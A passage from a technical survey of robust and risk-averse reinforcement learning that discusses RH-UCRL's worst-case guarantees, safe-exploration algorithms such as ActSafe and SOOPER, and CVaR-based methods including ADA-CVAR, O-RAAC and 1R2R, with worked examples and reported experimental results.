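The guarantee assumes that the planner can solve the max-min problem for any given dynamics. In the experiments, the agent's network was updated in small steps to raise the estimated return, and the adversary's network was updated to lower it. This process isn't guaranteed to reach the solution, and the two networks may keep reacting to each other without settling. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method that keeps successive policies close together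 converges better than this kind of alternating search. Finding the exact worst case is still intractable, so that method samples parameters and uses a neural network to estimate which is the worst.

An incomplete search for the worst case always makes a policy look more robust than it is. If the planner in the example had missed adversary 2 when evaluating A, it would have reported a guaranteed return of 4, although the true return could be as low as 3. The model can cause a similar error. Curi and colleagues fixed β at 1 in their experiments, so the error bounds were only one standard deviation wide. They recalibrated the ensemble on held-out data, but this falls short of the calibration the guarantee requires.

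The same problem affects the test, because a newly trained adversary may also miss the worst case. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied this for adversaries that distort what the agent observes, unlike RH-UCRL's. They trained 432 attackers of one type, each with different settings, against six defended agents. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent had little overlap with those that worked best against another. Results also varied with the type of attacker. One defended Walker had a return of about 4,700 against the strongest attacker of one type, but only about 1,600 against the strongest of another. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Curi and colleagues trained their test adversaries only with SAC, so the true worst-case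 returns may be lower than those they report. A more thorough search would take a lot of computation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) says that an optimal adversary requires considerable extra sampling and computation, which may be unavailable in some applications, and proposes to estimate the worst case without training one.

Even a perfect solution protects only against the disturbances the designer gave the adversary. A braking policy trained against every load and road surface may still fail when the sun blinds a camera. The theory also requires the adversary's action to change gradually with the state. On a road, friction can drop abruptly at the edge of a patch of ice. The theory can represent this only as a very steep change, which makes L_π̄, and therefore C, very large.

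### A robust result is not safe training

RH-UCRL needs to run the adversary during training. For the car, Curi and colleagues say this means doing braking manoeuvres while changing, for example, the road surface. They describe the method as suitable for exploration on a real system, but the agent tries policies that may perform badly, under the conditions that seem worst for them. In the example, the first episode ran policy B when its return could have been as low as 1. If a return of 1 meant a crash, the car could have crashed during training, even though the algorithm later output A.

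Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, compare RH-UCRL with RHC-UCRL, a version with a safety limit. On a cart-pole task, the limit was 30, measured by the cart's distance from the centre. RH-UCRL exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and never returned below it, while RHC-UCRL stayed within it and earned slightly more reward. On a pendulum task, RH-UCRL earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe region throughout the evaluation. These violations are not surprising, because RH-UCRL maximises reward without taking the limit into account.

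Adding a limit on cost is hard because the adversary that reduces the reward most may not be the one that raises the cost most. Ganguly and colleagues therefore subtract a large penalty whenever a policy breaks the limit. However, their agent judges safety optimistically, so it may run a policy that is safe only under the more favourable of the plausible models. They prove that the average violation per episode shrinks to zero, which still allows serious violations early on. Their bounds also contain C^H β^H.

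Krause's group addressed safety during training with a different algorithm, ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). It follows the textbook advice to explore optimistically but be pessimistic about safety, so the agent may run a policy only if its expected cost stays within a limit under the worst plausible model. ActSafe also assumes that at least one policy is known to be safe at the start, for instance from a simulator, because without any prior knowledge the agent could not choose a safe first action.

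Learning then has two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and runs the safe policies that lead to the states where its model is most uncertain. As the model improves, the worst plausible cost of other policies falls, and more of them qualify as safe. A car might brake gently at first, then more firmly once it has learned how the tyres respond. This stage is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data to show that this policy is safe. In the second stage, the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that now qualify.

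For systems that a Gaussian process can model, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost limit. The final policy is also close to the best one the agent can reach by expanding the safe set. The number of episodes this takes grows roughly with H⁶, which is fast but far slower than C^H. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. ActSafe protects the system from the agent's ignorance during training, but it has no adversary, so it does not prepare the policy for conditions that change afterwards.

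In tests on a pendulum and a cart-pole with Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the best-guess model did incur them, as did an exploration method without safety constraints, but ActSafe's caution left it with a lower reward than either. For tasks in which the agent learns from images, As and colleagues used neural networks and first allowed 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count. ActSafe still broke the safety limits sometimes after that, but far less often than the methods they compared it with. The warm-up is a significant concession because a physical robot could do damage during it. As and colleagues argue that an engineer could supervise this stage in a controlled setting.

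The group's later algorithm, SOOPER, drops the separate exploration stage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that an agent that ignores reward while it explores may perform arbitrarily badly. SOOPER pursues reward from the start, with a bonus for uncertainty, and relies on a cautious backup policy. At each step it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and switches to the backup policy if the sum reaches the limit. Wendl and colleagues tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a backup policy from a simulator. In five runs, the car roughly doubled the backup policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. The safety guarantee requires a backup policy that is safe under every model plausible before training.

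## Guarding against rare bad outcomes: risk-averse learning

Krause co-developed two algorithms for risk-averse learning, ADA-CVAR and O-RAAC. ADA-CVAR trains ordinary predictors such as image classifiers, and O-RAAC learns a policy without learning the dynamics, so neither is model-based. They are included here because they guard against bad chance outcomes, which H-UCRL and RH-UCRL do not. H-UCRL and RH-UCRL evaluate a policy by its return averaged over the noise, so a policy that usually does well but crashes in one episode out of twenty can score highly, even under the worst plausible model. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) describes this kind of worst-case planning as averse to epistemic uncertainty but neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty.

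### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns, nine of 90 and one of −10. The mean is 80. The 0.1-CVaR is −10, because the worst tenth is the single bad return, and the 0.2-CVaR is 40, the average of −10 and 90. Another policy always returns 60, so its CVaR is 60 at every α. An agent that maximises the mean picks the risky policy, while one that maximises CVaR picks the steady one whenever α is below 1/3. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst possible outcome.

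For returns, the worst tail is the low end of the distribution, so the agent tries to maximize the CVaR. For losses, such as a classifier's errors, it is the high end, so the learner tries to minimize the CVaR.

CVaR also has a second definition, its dual form:

CVaR_α[Z] = min_Q E_Q[Z], over all distributions Q with Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every outcome z

Here P is the actual distribution of the return Z. The CVaR is the worst average that an opponent could produce by changing P to another distribution Q, if it may raise each probability by a factor of at most 1/α. With α = 0.2, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad return in the example from 0.1 to 0.5. The average is then 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40, the same as before. If the bad return turns out to be five times as common as in the data, the policy will still average 40. Risk aversion therefore also protects against some changes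 in the data. But Q cannot include outcomes that have zero probability under P.

### ADA-CVAR: training on the hardest examples

*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019), which Krause co-wrote and which appeared at a conference in 2020, applies CVaR to learning from N labelled examples. A predictor with a low average loss may still do badly on a few difficult examples. Minimising the 0.1-CVaR means reducing the average loss on the tenth of the examples that are hardest for the predictor at that point in training.

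The standard method minimises

ℓ + (1/α) · average of max(0, L_i(θ) − ℓ)

over both the predictor's parameters θ and a threshold ℓ, where L_i is the loss on example i. Examples with losses below the threshold drop out. This works well when the computer can process all the data at every step, but neural networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data. Only about a fraction α of each mini-batch then contributes to the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with each parameter, and its contribution is 1/α times the usual size. With α = 0.01 and batches of 64, about half the batches contain no hard example at all, and in the rest each hard example counts a hundredfold. Training is therefore very noisy.

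ADA-CVAR changes which examples the learner sees. It sets up a game between a learner and a sampler:

1. The sampler picks example i with probability q_i. At the start, all the probabilities are equal.
2. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example.
3. The sampler multiplies the example's weight by exp(η L_i / q_i), where η is a step size, and recomputes the probabilities.

The sampler picks hard examples more and more often, and each example it picks contributes a gradient of normal size. The dual form caps each probability q_i at 1/(αN), which is 1/α times its starting value of 1/N. At the extreme, the sampler picks evenly among the αN hardest examples.

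The sampler also has an exploration problem, because it observes only the loss of the example it has just picked. There are too many possible sets of αN examples to compare directly, so Curi and colleagues keep one weight per example and use a determinantal point process, a distribution over sets, to turn the weights into probabilities that respect the limit.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected CVaR on the training data after T steps exceeds the lowest possible value by at most O(√(N log N / T)) plus the learner's own optimisation error. This bound is weak for large data sets. If the hidden constant is 1, reducing the first term to 0.1 with 50,000 examples takes about 54 million steps, or over a thousand passes through the data. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can nearly solve a weighted training problem in each round, which cannot be guaranteed for a neural network.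 New data adds a further error of order 1/(α√N), which grows as α shrinks because the tail then contains fewer examples to learn from.

ADA-CVAR trained quickly in image classification tests. It needed 7 passes through the data to reach 85% training accuracy, compared with 9 for training on the average loss and 21 for a smoothed version of the CVaR. The standard truncated method never passed 70%. The truncated and smoothed methods both tended to overflow numerically at normal learning rates, so Curi and colleagues had to train them more slowly.

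A low CVaR doesn't always mean a good predictor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the truncated method had the lowest CVaR, 2.02, but classified only 59% of the test images correctly. It had learned to give every class a similar probability, so it was rarely confident and wrong. ADA-CVAR and average-loss training both classified 94% correctly, and ADA-CVAR's CVaR was modestly lower, at 2.36 against 2.49.

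Curi and colleagues also tested how well ADA-CVAR protects against changes in the data. They took eight two-class data sets and removed examples from the larger class until it made up only 10% of the training data, leaving the test data unchanged. ADA-CVAR had or tied for the highest accuracy on seven of the eight. On one set of gene sequences it scored 84%, against 50% for average-loss training. On three data sets, though, its accuracy was below 50%, worse than guessing. When Curi and colleagues balanced the training data by duplicating examples of the rarer class, average-loss training did about as well as ADA-CVAR. Duplication requires knowing that the test data will be roughly balanced, whereas ADA-CVAR can be used without knowing which class will become more common. Combining duplication with ADA-CVAR worked better than either alone on most of the data sets.

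On CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, ADA-CVAR clearly did better than average-loss training for one neural network, but the two methods performed similarly for another. Curi and colleagues suggest that the second network may have fitted the training data almost perfectly. If every training loss is zero, the mean and the CVaR are both zero, so risk-averse training has no loss left to reduce.

### O-RAAC: risk aversion from past data

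In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) apply CVaR to offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past data with no new trials. They work offline because exploration is often too dangerous in applications where rare failures matter most. Their algorithm, O-RAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic), has three parts.

The critic learns the whole distribution of the return that follows an action, not only its mean. It uses a recursion in which the return Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s', a'), where r is the immediate reward, s' is the next state, a' is the policy's next action and γ is a discount on later rewards. CVaR has no such simple recursion, so O-RAAC learns the distribution first and computes the CVaR from it. The critic is a neural network that takes a state, an action and a level τ, and outputs the return that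 a fraction τ of outcomes fall below. At τ = 0.1, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output down until only a tenth of outcomes lie below it. The 0.1-CVaR is then the average output for τ between 0 and 0.1.

The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise this CVaR at the states in the data.

The imitation component keeps the actor close to the data. A generative network learns to produce actions b like those in the data, and the policy adds a limited correction:

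a = b + c · ξ(s, b)

where ξ is the part that learns to be risk-averse and c limits its size. Without this limit, the actor could choose actions that are missing from the data, where the critic's output is a guess, and the recursion would spread the errors to other states. The right c depends on the task. When c is too small the policy copies the recorded behaviour, and when it is too large the errors return. Values between 0.05 and 0.5 worked best.

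Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested the risk-averse part by itself, under the name RAAC, on a simulated car that could practise freely. The car had to reach a goal quickly, and at each step above a speed limit it had a 20% chance of a penalty of 25. A risk-neutral agent accelerated as hard as possible and spent 13 of its 24 steps above the limit. Its mean return was 79.8 and its 0.1-CVaR was 15.6. RAAC stayed below the limit and took 33 steps. This removed all the randomness, so its mean return and CVaR were both 48.0, but its mean was 40% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. A rival risk-averse method that assumed normally distributed returns estimated the tail wrongly and drove as fast as the risk-neutral agent.

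For the offline tests, the researchers used data recorded from simulated robots running either a mediocre policy ("medium") or a good one ("expert"). The simulations are deterministic, so the researchers added random penalties. Half-Cheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 at each step above a speed limit. Each cell in the table gives the 0.1-CVaR, then the mean.

| Method | Half-Cheetah medium | Half-Cheetah expert | Walker medium | Hopper medium |
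|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC, trained for 0.1-CVaR | 214 / 331 | 595 / 1180 | 751 / 1282 | 1416 / 1482 |
| O-RAAC, trained for 0.25-CVaR | 252 / 317 | 695 / 1185 | 497 / 1257 | 1108 / 1337 |
| Same design, trained for the mean | 66 / 341 | 556 / 1010 | 31 / 308 | 1008 / 1098 |
| Imitation alone | 10 / 354 | 260 / 754 | −84 / 425 | 727 / 1081 |
| RAAC (no imitation) | −55 / −52 | 3 / 30 | 55 / 92 | 71 / 113 |

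O-RAAC had a higher CVaR than every rival method on all the data sets, often with little or no reduction in the mean. On Half-Cheetah, however, training for the 0.25-CVaR gave a better 0.1-CVaR than training for the 0.1-CVaR. This may be because the most extreme outcomes are rare in the data, so the critic estimates them poorly, and a wider tail gives the actor a steadier target. Training for the 0.1-CVaR worked better on Walker and Hopper, and results on the Half-Cheetah expert data set varied so much between runs that the difference there may be due to chance.

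The scores are also more favourable than a truly offline user could expect. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested each policy in the simulator at intervals during training and reported the version with the best CVaR. Someone with only the recorded data could not select a version this way.

### Chance losses and missing data

RAAC has the same critic and risk-averse objective as O-RAAC, but no imitation. On Half-Cheetah medium, its 0.1-CVaR was −55, against 214 for O-RAAC. Its mean was −52, so it did badly on average as well as in the worst cases. RAAC worked in the car example because the agent could try an action and correct the critic. Offline, the actor can settle on an action that the critic wrongly rates highly, and no new data will reveal the mistake. Optimizing the CVaR doesn't prevent this, because the CVaR is computed from the same incorrect return distribution.

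Guarding against losses due to chance therefore did not remove the need for caution about missing data. Armengol Urpí and colleagues argue from the dual form of CVaR that maximising it is itself a kind of pessimism. This is true for outcomes in the data, but reweighting those outcomes cannot account for a crash that was never recorded.

A different form of caution is to subtract a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. MOPO, a model-based method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the reward at each step wherever the model is uncertain. In outline, it maximises the sum of

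r(s, a) − λ ‖σ(s, a)‖

which is SOMBRL's objective with the sign of the bonus reversed. The sign changes because an offline agent would bear the risk of an uncertain action and learn nothing from it. The penalty lets the agent move further from the recorded behaviour than imitation does, as long as the model is reliable there, but it only works if σ really is large where data are missing.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion for both purposes. Their algorithm, 1R2R, samples possible next states from an ensemble of models and trains the policy on the worst of them. These samples differ because of noise and because the models disagree. In a simple case with normal distributions, the 0.1-CVaR of the next state's value is its mean minus

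1.75 |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where σ_A is the size of the noise, σ_E is the disagreement between models and K is how steeply the value changes with the state. An action with σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 gets the same penalty as one with σ_A = 5 and σ_E = 0. Risk aversion can thus guard against missing data if the distribution it works on includes the agent's ignorance. When Rigter and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single model, which left only aversion to chance, training became unstable on some data sets.

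Their currency-exchange task shows the opposite failure. The agent has to convert one currency into another before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. RAMBO, which trains on a pessimistic model but averages over chance, had a mean score of 99.6 and a 0.1-CVaR of 28.7. 1R2R had a mean of 78.8 and a CVaR of 64.0, and even with a single model it had 80.1 and 61.3. The data came from a random policy that had probably tried most actions, so chance mattered much more than ignorance. But in a simulated HIV treatment task, RAMBO's CVaR of 52.5 was close to 1R2R's 53.9. MOPO's CVaR was 55.0 on the currency task, with large differences between runs, and 0 on the HIV task. O-RAAC scored close to 0 on both tasks, so imitation did not make it reliable outside the robot tasks.

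An agent can be cautious about chance while being optimistic about what it doesn't know. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) describes such a method for agents that can still explore. It adds optimism to the learned distribution of returns to quickly find a policy with a high CVaR.

### One state at a time or the whole episode

At each state, O-RAAC's actor maximises the CVaR of the return from that state onwards. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, argue that this differs from maximising the CVaR of the whole episode's return, and they list O-RAAC among the methods with this problem.

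An invented example shows the difference for α = 0.2. An episode begins with a 10% chance of losing 100. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state and chooses between a certain 6 and a gamble that yields 20 with 90% probability and −10 otherwise. The gamble's 0.2-CVaR is 5, so an agent that considers only future rewards always takes the 6. This gives its whole episodes a 0.2-CVaR of −44, while always gambling would give −45. The best policy takes the gamble after the loss and the 6 otherwise, which gives −38.5. After the loss, the episode is among the worst fifth whatever happens next, so the agent should maximise its average reward, which is 17 for the gamble. Without the loss, a result of −10 would put the episode into the worst fifth, so the agent should take the 6.

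The best action therefore depends on the rewards so far, but O-RAAC's policy ignores them. Armengol Urpí and colleagues justify policies that look only at the present state with a theorem by Ruszczyński. That theorem is about nested risk, which applies the risk measure again at every step to the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Their stated goal, however, is the CVaR of the total return. O-RAAC may not optimise nested risk either. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that methods of this type optimise neither nested nor whole-episode risk. The problem can be serious in practice. In a test in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that chose the action with the best CVaR at each state learned a noisy policy that seemed to make no sense.

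Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that including the total reward so far in the state solves the problem. Moghimi and Ku use this in an algorithm that can learn offline and alternates between two steps. For CVaR, it first sets a threshold from the current policy's distribution of total returns. It then trains the policy to reduce the average shortfall below that threshold, which is an ordinary problem of optimizing an average once the state includes the running total. In the example, the threshold is 6. After the loss, every outcome falls below the threshold, so only the average return matters. If the loss doesn't occur, only the gamble can lead to a return below 6.

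Moghimi and Ku compared one version of their algorithm with O-RAAC on offline data, using an objective that combined CVaR with some weight on the mean. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Their 0.2-CVaR was 82 against 6 for O-RAAC on Walker, 43 against 27 on Hopper, and 39 against 19 on Half-Cheetah. These differences overstate the value of whole-episode risk because they started from a stronger base algorithm, as they acknowledge. Without risk aversion, that base algorithm scored 70, 57 and 43 on the same tasks. The new objective raised the score on Walker but lowered it on Hopper, which they attribute to noisy estimates of the tail. A simulated trading task provides better evidence, because there they changed only how the algorithm applied the risk measure. Applying it separately at each state gave a more conservative policy with a lower average return.

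Another approach uses the dual form of CVaR to break the whole-episode CVaR into steps, with a risk level that changes as the episode unfolds. It is appealing because one trained policy might serve every initial risk level, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that no single policy of this kind can be best at all of them. In Bäuerle and Ott's version of the running-total approach, the agent gets no signal until the episode ends. Muni and colleagues rewrite the objective so that each step has its own reward, equal to the change in the shortfall, without changing which policy is best.

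Whole-episode risk may still be the wrong objective when data are missing. Rigter and colleagues chose nested risk for 1R2R partly because it enforces caution at every step and so keeps the policy near the data. In the example, the whole-episode agent stops being cautious once it has lost 100. That is correct if it knows the odds of the gamble, but if the data don't include that action, the average of 17 is only a guess.
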